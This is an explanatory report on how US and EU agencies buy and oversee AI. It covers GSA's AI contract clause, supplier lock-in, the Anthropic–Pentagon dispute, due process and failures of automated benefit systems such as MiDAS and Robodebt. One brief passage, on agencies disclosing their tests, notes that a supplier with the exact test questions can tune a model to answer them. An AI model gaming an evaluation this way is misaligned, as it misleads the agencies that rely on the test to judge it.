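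When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom work and document the deletion. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that this expressly includes fine-tuned model weights, search indexes and caches, so deleting the uploaded files is not enough. The agency must collect anything it wants to keep before the deletion.

#### Notice of changes

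The clause gives contractors several deadlines.

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| A material change makes outputs less accurate or more biased, or weakens safeguards | Tell the government within 7 calendar days of identifying it |
| The contractor replaces a major version | Use reasonable efforts to offer both versions side by side for at least 30 calendar days |
| The contractor replaces a minor version | The same, for at least 15 calendar days |
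| Another company retires the underlying model | Pass on the news within 5 business days and use best efforts to provide the replacement when it is available |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | Tell the contracting officer within 72 hours |

The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after the change was made. Suppose a supplier updates the letter-summarising tool on 1 March, discovers on 20 April that the new version leaves out more diagnoses, and tells the agency on 27 April. By then the agency has used the worse version for eight weeks, on nearly 190,000 claims. A supplier that never tests for omitted diagnoses would have nothing to report. An update might also improve the tool for most customers but make it worse at reading old handwritten letters, which only the benefits agency still receives in bulk.

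Access to the replacement model is more useful, since the agency can compare the two versions itself. Thirty days is enough to find large problems. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 2% of summaries and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one. Checking 400 summaries from the new version would take about 67 hours and would probably reveal a rise in the error rate to 6%. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% reliably, the agency would need about 3,800 summaries from each version, or fewer if the two versions tend to make the same mistakes. Checking the 3,800 from one version would take more than 630 hours, or four people's full-time work for a month, and few agencies could do that within 15 days.

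Many contractors don't make the underlying model and can't decide when it will be withdrawn. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its models on 30 November. A contractor that took the full five business days it was allowed for passing on this notice would have told the agency by 7 October, leaving the agency 54 days. That is workable, but the notice period was Anthropic's own practice, and another developer could give less notice without putting the contractor in breach.

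#### Testing, records and suspension

The government may run its own automated tests on the system in the form its staff use, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the means to do so. This is probably the most valuable right in the clause, because an agency that reruns its own test questions doesn't have to rely on the supplier to notice changes.

Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the rules let the government keep its testing methods secret. In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), the trade group wanted agencies to disclose their benchmarks at contract time. Suppliers can reasonably object to losing business over a test they've never seen, but a supplier that has the exact questions can tune a model to answer them. An agency could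 avoid both problems by disclosing what it will measure, how it will score the answers and what score it requires, while keeping the test cases secret.

For agents, the contractor must make available a summary of recorded intermediate steps, such as which sources the software consulted and which model handled a request. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would still help an agency find out whether the software summarized a letter incorrectly because it used the wrong letter or misread the right one.

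The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order with $800,000 in shutdown costs, the contractor would owe $500,000 and the agency would pay the remaining $300,000.

### What GSA changed after objections

The clause went through two drafts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) set out the first in March, and it covered all AI. It gave the government a licence to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", and its terms overrode the supplier's own safety policies. An article in Lawfare called this draft "governance by sledgehammer" because it sought to control the product as well as protect the government's data.

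The draft also made each contractor responsible for its suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a firm with 200 employees that sells a document tool to Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that its AI provider met every term, even though it had bought access to the model under a standard online agreement it couldn't negotiate.

GSA published a second draft in June and invited comments. The draft scaled back the broad licence and protected suppliers' existing property, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Another Wiley alert, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, reported that GSA also removed a rule barring AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

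Suppliers still had complaints. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said that the clause's duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its developer may not know who uses it. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted to exempt firms that only provide a service built on someone else's commercial model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft was out of line with commercial practice and left unclear when data counted as "processed by" a model. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI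 principles", a phrase from President Trump's 2025 order against what he called "woke AI".

The table compares the June draft with the final clause, mainly as Will (2026) describes them in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building in partisan judgments | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective and to admit uncertainty |
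| Companies that must accept the terms | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers, by role | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Main contractor's checks on them | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to vet them |
| Foreign control of open models | Few exceptions | Contractors need not pass these terms on for fully open models or open-source components |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

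Linking the duties to data is a clear improvement. A flow-down, which is a contract duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors, protects nothing if the subcontractor never receives government data. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, it sends no claims to the developer. But if it sends each letter over the internet to another firm's model, that firm receives the data and should have to protect it.

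The treatment of open models is less clear. The exception for foreign control covers fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the parameters. The developers of most well-known open models publish only the parameters, so those models don't qualify. It isn't obvious how a contractor would pass terms on to a foreign developer with which it has no agreement. The contractor may seldom have to, because the new definition of a subcontractor includes only firms that handle government data.

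Suppliers didn't get every change they wanted. The right to suspend became broader, the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and the clause now expressly covers office software with AI features. It also overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreements. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found some earlier commenters relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

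The public also has a stake in this negotiation, because a supplier's usage policy may prohibit things that the law allows, such as some kinds of surveillance. GSA left room for such restrictions when it dropped the rule against refusals. People who distrust the government's use of personal data may welcome them, but others will object that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government may do, which was the main issue in the dispute over Anthropic.

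### Supplier lock-in

An agency may have the right to reject a new model but be unable to afford to do so because it is locked in to its supplier. Lock-in means that an agency stays with a supplier it would not choose again because changing would cost too much. The cost of changing grows gradually as engineers write data feeds for the supplier's format, caseworkers learn its screens, and data scientists tune thresholds and instructions to how one model behaves. The agency would also have to test a replacement and probably put it through another security assessment.

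Suppose a rival offers the benefits agency an equally good service, but moving would cost $700,000. Over a three-year renewal, the present supplier could charge about $233,000 a year more than the rival before moving would save the agency money. A low introductory price can lead an agency into this position. In August 2025, GSA arranged for agencies to use ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar for the first year. This made the services easy to try, but agencies still didn't know what they would pay once they depended on them.

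The agency can reduce the cost of changing suppliers by owning the things that would be hardest to recreate, including its test cases, the outcomes of past checks, the instructions it gives to the model and the code that connects the model to its databases. It can also put a small piece of its own software between the claims system and the supplier's model, so that engineers would need to change one connection instead of twenty. This takes extra work at the start and may prevent the agency from using features that only one supplier offers.

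Price and lock-in usually matter at renewal, which an agency can plan for. An agency can also lose a supplier mid-contract, even if the supplier has not failed or gone bankrupt.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered but legally available facts into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

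The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude in either way, that the law already set limits, and that a company should not have a veto over military decisions. Its argument is strong where Congress and the courts actively supervise the military, but weaker for surveillance that uses new technology, which the law may allow only because legislators never expected it to be possible.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents this "very public breakup" as the background to GSA's March draft clause, which includes a licence for any lawful purpose and a rule against refusals. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened the company's business with other defence contractors.

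The order applied far beyond the military uses in dispute. Even a civilian office that used Claude to summarise letters had to find another model. GSA removed Anthropic from its catalogue and from a website where federal staff could try AI tools. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. A chatbot is relatively easy to move because staff can type the same questions into a different one. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into classified work, had up to six months to replace it.

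Six months is short for a system that needs new approvals. ChatGPT's FedRAMP approval took longer than that even with priority, so an agency without an approved alternative could have run out of time. Moving the new model onto a classified network would have added more time.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's label. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second label based on a different law. Agencies had to decide whether to keep preparing for a change that a court might cancel. GSA and Anthropic reached an agreement in October 2026. GSA doesn't decide which suppliers the Pentagon trusts, so civilian and military agencies may still have different options.

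The new contract clause would not have protected agencies from this, because its deadlines and testing periods bind the supplier, and here the government ended the use. As a practical precaution, the agency with the letter-summarising tool could have a second model approved in advance and run its test questions on both every few months. It would pay for some duplicate work, and the second model might be slightly worse, but staff would know beforehand which letters that model handles badly and so which ones they would have to read themselves.

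## Public duties: testing, explanation, human review and appeal

A contract sets out a supplier's duties to the agency. The agency also has duties to the people whose claims the model ranks, and these duties are the same whether agency staff or a contractor built the model.

### What the agency owes a claimant

Suppose the benefits agency concludes that a claimant hid some earnings, and wants to stop their payments and recover $3,000. The agency has to tell the claimant early enough for them to respond, and has to say which facts it is relying on. The claimant must be able to dispute those facts with someone who has the power to change the decision, and an official has to answer for the decision if it is wrong.

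In the United States these duties rest mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which bars the government from taking people's property without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Court told courts what to weigh in deciding how much procedure is enough: what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government.

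A model mostly affects how likely a mistake is. If the agency stopped payment on every flagged claim, it would wrongly cut off the 700 people a month whose flagged claims are correct, and a court would almost certainly require a hearing first. If a flag only makes a caseworker reread the file, nobody has lost anything yet, and the agency owes the claimant much less process.

The reasons for a decision are also different from the reasons for a score. A claimant might learn that three changes of address raised their score, which explains why a caseworker opened the file but doesn't justify stopping a benefit. A valid ground could be that an employer reported paying the claimant $900 in a month for which they declared no income, and the claimant could answer that with a payslip. If the agency can't explain why it stopped the benefit without mentioning the model, it probably had no grounds to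 stop it. The agency must also be able to justify selecting the claimant for investigation, because being investigated is a burden and a biased model spreads that burden unfairly, as Amsterdam found.

### What the software has to record

Suppose the model gives a claim a score of 0.81 on 4 March, above the threshold of 0.75, and a caseworker stops the payment. The claimant appeals in August. By then the data scientist has retrained the model twice and a clerk has corrected the claimant's address, so the same claim now scores 0.62. Nobody can reconstruct the March decision unless the system saved the model version and the claim data at the time.

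| Duty | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Record when and how the agency sent each notice, and alert staff to returned letters and unopened messages |
| Reasons | Save the inputs exactly as the model received them, and where each came from |
| Justifying the selection | Save the model version, the threshold and the version of the surrounding code, so that staff can reproduce the score |
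| A chance to contest | Pause collection during an appeal, and send corrections to every system that copied the wrong fact |
| A responsible official | Log who decided, when, what they had in front of them, and whether they departed from the model's result |

At 5 kilobytes a claim, the records for a year's 1.2 million claims take up 6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. But engineers have to build this storage in before launch, because nobody can recover an input that the system has already overwritten.

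An agency that uses a language model to summarize letters has to save each summary and the instructions that produced it, as well as the letter. The model's output is usually partly random, so a second run on the same letter may give a different summary, and the supplier may have retired the model by the time of an appeal.

Federal records law helps only partly. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats models and code written by or for an agency, and copies of agency records used to train AI, as likely federal records. Agencies may destroy these only under an approved schedule. A matching agreement may require them to destroy the same training data by a fixed date, so lawyers would have to reconcile the two requirements. Prompts and outputs are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them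 for official business. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported in August that the guidance offers no single approach for every case. An output is more likely to be a record if staff rely on it in a decision, but a caseworker who reads a chatbot's summary, decides the claim and closes the window may leave no copy of the summary.

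### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency violated nearly all of these duties with one system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency launched MiDAS in October 2013, and it could find people guilty of fraud and collect money from them without any employee taking part. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes how the system worked.

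| Step | What MiDAS did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Looked for gaps between employers' wage reports and what claimants had reported | A gap can have an innocent cause |
| Questionnaire | Sent a multiple-choice form, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper | Some people had moved, or had stopped checking their accounts |
| Decision | Found fraud if the person didn't answer or chose certain options | It had no means of judging intent |
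| Notice | Issued two forms with the same title and number, and a list of debts | The forms didn't explain why the agency thought the error was deliberate |
| Collection | After 30 days demanded payment, then took tax refunds, then wages | Many people learned of the debt only after the time for appeal had passed |

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In 2015 she received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account.

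MiDAS reached these findings by following "logic trees", fixed rules that agency staff had written, not by machine learning. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Employers reported wages by the quarter, and in one of its worst practices, the agency sometimes divided them evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job, this method would assign them $500 for every week. The seven weeks in which they truthfully reported no earnings would then look like seven false statements.

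#### How often it was wrong

A state review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). MiDAS's precision, the measure used for the claims model, was therefore about 6.5%. Accounts differ on who did the review. The press report describes a state inquiry requested by a member of Congress, while the summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, attributes it to Michigan's Auditor General. In a letter to the Auditor General's office, the agency's later director accepted the figure and blamed the system on an earlier governor (Dale, 2023).

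The 93% applies only to findings made with no staff involvement. In a wider review finished in August 2017, the state examined more than 62,000 fraud cases that people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them (71%), as WKAR (2017) reported.

The state promised refunds of more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By February 2019 it had paid nearly 40,000 people an average of about $520 each and was still looking for roughly 500 others, according to the Michigan Governor's Office's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds did not help people who had gone bankrupt in the meantime. In 2022 the state paid another $20 million to settle a class action, and it later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million,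 as Bridge Michigan reported.

#### What the courts decided

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, a US Labor Department official told the agency that an automated system may not make such a finding. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. A 2017 settlement made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017), and Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

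Compensation took longer. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It admitted in September 2015 that he had done nothing wrong, and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for damages if it violates their right to due process and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim, and the third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case.

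Individual officials have mostly escaped liability. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let a claim against several of them continue because the plaintiffs said they had lost benefits without warning. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices, with a right of appeal, months or years before it took any money. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court gave two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. One was the director, whose name appeared on the fraud forms as the person who had authorised them. She testified that she knew of no problems with the system. The other, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded".

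The case also shows the value of a log. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided one plaintiff's case, but the system's log marked each change of status "batch", its term for an automatic step. The changes occurred seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, argues that due process and privacy law were designed to restrain human officials and aren't enough to control automated fraud detection. The MiDAS case supports at least part of that argument. Each claimant saw only their own letter, and an appeal could correct only one decision. The pattern of errors became visible when someone reviewed thousands of cases together, and that kind of review is a job for the agency and its auditors.

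### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale in a scheme known as Robodebt, which also used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government divided people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and demanded repayment if the result didn't match what they had reported. People had to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

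The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved some machine learning. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back a whole year's allowance, or several years', over a small error. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to choose applications for manual checks, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But officials had picked out many families without the model, by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency. The demands for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law. Brookings notes that the scandal contributed to the fall of the Dutch government.

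In all three cases, the worst harm came from how officials acted on a discrepancy or a flag. A more accurate model would have reduced the number of victims, but those who remained would still not have had a proper hearing.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

The main federal rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. The claims model would therefore be presumed high-impact, and the agency would have to follow seven minimum practices.

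| Practice | What it would mean for the claims model |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Try the model in conditions like those of daily use; if a supplier withholds its workings, send it test claims and study the results |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; a colleague who did not help develop it reviews this, and an official signs to accept the risk |
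| Monitoring | Watch for worse results or new harms, especially after a change in the model or the claims |
| Training | Teach caseworkers what a score means and what to do with it |
| Human oversight | Decide who can intervene, and add a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let claimants and staff comment on the system, where appropriate |

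Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. They had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate that decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by the April deadline. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has approved them and, when possible, people can opt in or out. A claimant in a pilot may therefore have less protection than one whose claim goes through a finished system.

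The practices are sensible, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency for skipping its impact assessment. Unlike the 2024 memorandum it replaced, it doesn't require agencies to tell people when AI played a part in a decision against them. Its definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. A federal agency could therefore skip all seven practices for a system like MiDAS but would have to follow them for a far more careful system that learned from data, though due process would still apply to both.

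### How agencies have complied

Brookings found 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, 12.3% of the total. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required risk-management information. An agency may have tested a tool and not reported it, so a blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but people affected by the tool can't tell whether the safeguard exists.

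Agencies can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a use. The researchers matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those in the stricter category in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved out, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, while eight other uses moved in. The test for the category had changed from AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is a principal basis for it, and agencies gave this as the reason for more than half of the 32 removals. Agencies also listed a further group of uses, 110 by FedScoop's count, as presumed high-impact but judged not to be.

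"Principal basis" is hard to apply because most models inform a person who then decides. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency excluded such tools from the category, while the border agency included them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many harmless tools, but it would make it harder for agencies to classify tools in whatever way suits them.

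By the deadline, Veterans Affairs had completed the risk information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and taken four others out of deployment, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The Energy Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. It also reported one of the few waivers, for a document-search tool, although it had not classed that tool as high-impact. Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had published no update.

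Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. The border agency had downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier list of safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the minimum practices. For a new airport screening tool, the department marked the appeal process "not applicable", although a wrong result could presumably stop someone from flying. It also retired a score, in use since 2019, that rated how likely immigrants were to abscond. The deadline led agencies to review the systems they were running, but outsiders could not check most of what the agencies reported.

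### What the EU AI Act asks of public bodies

The EU's AI Act gives individuals more protection. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The claims model would probably count as high-risk.

| Subject | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Way out of the strict category | The output is not a principal basis for the decision | The system does not materially influence the decision, but this never applies if it profiles people |
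| Telling people | No general duty | Public bodies must tell people that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them |
| Explanation | None beyond existing law | A right to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Assessment before use | Impact assessment, reviewed inside the agency | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights, notified to a national authority |
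| Logs | Traceability where possible | At least six months, if the public body controls the logs |
| Enforcement | OMB | National authorities; each country decides whether they can fine public bodies |

The rule on profiling matters most for the claims model, which evaluates individuals from personal data. The agency would therefore have these duties even though a caseworker makes the final decision. But keeping logs for six months would be too short for many appeals, and some people under MiDAS didn't learn of a debt for longer than that.

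The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public bodies until August 2030 to bring most older systems into line. The European Commission then proposed delaying the start of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027. Parliament and the member states each adopted a position on the proposal, then began negotiating on 28 April 2026, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a website that tracks the Act. A public body should plan around the later date only if it appears in the amended text published in the EU's Official Journal.

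Like the American memorandum, the AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. But the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts any decision with serious effects that a computer makes alone, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data, so it would have applied to MiDAS. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. Under that ruling, the restriction still applies when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

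### Does human review correct the model's errors?

The American government has moved the other way. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including tools that evaluate applicants, generally aren't high-impact. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result, the justification for the decision comes from that review. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, who objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the minimum practices.

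The office's argument works if the review is independent. That is doubtful when software ranks 400 applicants and a manager opens only the top 20 files, because nobody has reviewed the other 380. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

MiDAS provides some evidence on how well people correct a computer's mistakes. Besides the fully automatic cases, the agency had about 28,000 in which the computer had identified the person but staff had some involvement. Halfway through its review of these, it had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is still a terrible error rate, though much lower than the 93% for the fully automatic cases. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways,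 so we can't attribute the whole gap to staff involvement.

Staff could do little better than the computer because they often applied the same logic trees, which treated a failure to respond as fraud. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged someone's quarterly wages.

The agency's consultants had proposed more human review than MiDAS ended up with. They wanted the system to recommend a decision and an examiner to confirm it, but an examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. They also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The extra step and the push to change the culture would have given a busy examiner reason to agree with the system.

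Reviewers can do well in better conditions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The caller's account and county records also gave them grounds for disagreeing.

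An agency can test its own reviewers. A good reviewer of the claims model's flags should clear about 700 of every 1,000, so one who confirms 950 must be wrong on at least 650. Managers can also slip in old claims whose true outcome they know and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. They can also have reviewers judge some claims before seeing the score, then compare those decisions with the ones made after seeing it.

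### The staff that review needs

If a caseworker needs 45 minutes to review a claim properly, which means reading the file, calling the employer and hearing the claimant's side, then 1,000 flagged claims a month take 750 hours, or about six people working 130 hours each. At five minutes a claim, one person could handle them all, but would do little more than glance at the score. Appeals need more staff, who should not be the people who made the original decisions.

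On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he blamed cutbacks and wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. He was talking mainly about IT and security tools, and would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, on networks that staff had analysed and monitored. His remarks don't show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers' loans or food aid. M-25-21 still requires human oversight if AI is a principal basis for such decisions.

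Officials from other agencies at the same event described different approaches. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop and compared AI to a gun in a child's hands, for which the adult remains responsible. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only particular models and monitors them continuously. The State Department teaches new foreign service officers which tools they may use and how. Limits on models and better training can reduce mistakes, but people whose benefits have stopped still need someone to hear their appeals.

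Agencies are also short of specialists who could test a model and tell reviewers where it tends to fail. Brookings counted 318 federal advertisements for technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, about 8% of all technical listings, up from 184 in 2021. Between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. An earlier recruitment drive aimed to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and 500 more by September 2025. Many who joined were still on probation when the new administration began cutting staff in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody has published how many left. Job advertisements are an imperfect measure, since an agency can train its existing staff, and they don't show the number of caseworkers, who would do most of the reviewing.

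An agency that can't hire more reviewers can reduce their workload by raising the model's threshold so that it flags fewer claims. If it has two reviewers instead of six, they can properly check about 350 claims a month, so the model should flag about that many. The agency would miss more incorrect claims, but a larger share of the people it investigated would have made one, and each person would get the full 45-minute review.

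## How far government differs from commercial deployment

A bank with too few staff to review flagged payments can stop offering the product that attracts most of the fraud, but a benefits agency with the same shortage must keep paying everyone who qualifies. Both can buy much the same software, so deploying one model in different organisations helps to separate the obstacles caused by machine learning from those caused by working in government.

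### One fraud model in three organisations

The table compares a US benefits agency, a bank and an online retailer that all want to use the same kind of fraud model.

| | Benefits agency | Bank | Online retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use data | Needs a law that allows the use, and any transfer from another agency | May use its own records to find fraud; privacy law limits other uses | May use its order records, within privacy law and its own published policy |
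| Approval to run | A security official's authorization to operate (ATO), plus OMB's practices for high-impact AI | The bank's own validation, which supervisors may examine | Its own managers |
| Tests on live users | Small pilots, but it can't withhold money it owes as an experiment | Possible, within rules on fair treatment | Common |
| Refusing customers | Not if they qualify | Often, but not on grounds such as race or religion | Nearly always, with similar exceptions |
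| Who pays for missed fraud | Taxpayers | Usually the bank, though a customer tricked into sending money may bear the loss | Usually the retailer, when the card company reverses the payment |
| Who pays for a false alarm | The claimant, who may have no other income | The customer, who can complain or change banks | The customer loses a purchase and the retailer loses a sale |
| Funding | Congress, on a request prepared about 18 months ahead | Revenue | Revenue or investors |
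| Right to stop | Can switch off the model but not the benefit | Can withdraw a product, usually after notice | Can stop selling |

A company may generally use its data in any way the law does not forbid, while an agency needs a law that permits what it does. This difference remains in Europe, even though purpose limitation binds both. The GDPR accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so a retailer can search its orders for fraud without a special law, provided that its customers' interests don't outweigh its own. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks.

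How quickly anyone notices a model's mistakes depends partly on who bears the losses. A retailer might use the model from the earlier example, which catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest cases, to screen a million orders, of which 1% are fraudulent. If each order sells for $100 and costs the retailer $80, canceling every flagged order avoids $720,000 in fraud losses but gives up $990,000 in profit on 49,500 honest orders. The retailer can see in its accounts that the model loses money, so a manager raises the threshold for flagging orders.

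If the agency uses the model on a million claims of $500 each and stops payment on every flag, it withholds $4.5 million from fraudsters and $24.75 million from honest claimants. In its accounts, all $29.25 million is money not paid out. Unless claimants appeal or somebody checks the flags, the model appears to save more money when it flags more honest people. Michigan's MiDAS ran for nearly two years with most of its fraud findings wrong. A retailer that wrongly turned away customers at that rate would have had a strong reason to stop much sooner.

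Government agencies also get money more slowly than businesses do. If fraud doubles in March, a bank can pay for a better model in April out of the losses it expects to avoid. The Technology Modernization Fund is a partial exception for federal agencies. It received $1 billion in pandemic-relief money on top of its initial $250 million. Brookings reports that the fund has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies, but that critics find its application process difficult.

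### Is the difference one of kind?

One view is that government differs fundamentally from business, because agencies can compel people, can't choose whom they serve and may act only where the law authorizes them. The opposing view is that hospitals, banks and small firms face most of the same obstacles, and that large technology companies are the exception.

Compulsion is a good reason to distinguish government from commercial deployment. Someone whose bank wrongly blocks a card can open an account elsewhere, but only the government agency pays unemployment benefit. The agency can also take a disputed debt out of a tax refund, as Michigan did, whereas a shop would first have to win a lawsuit. Because people can't switch to another agency, they need a right to appeal its decisions.

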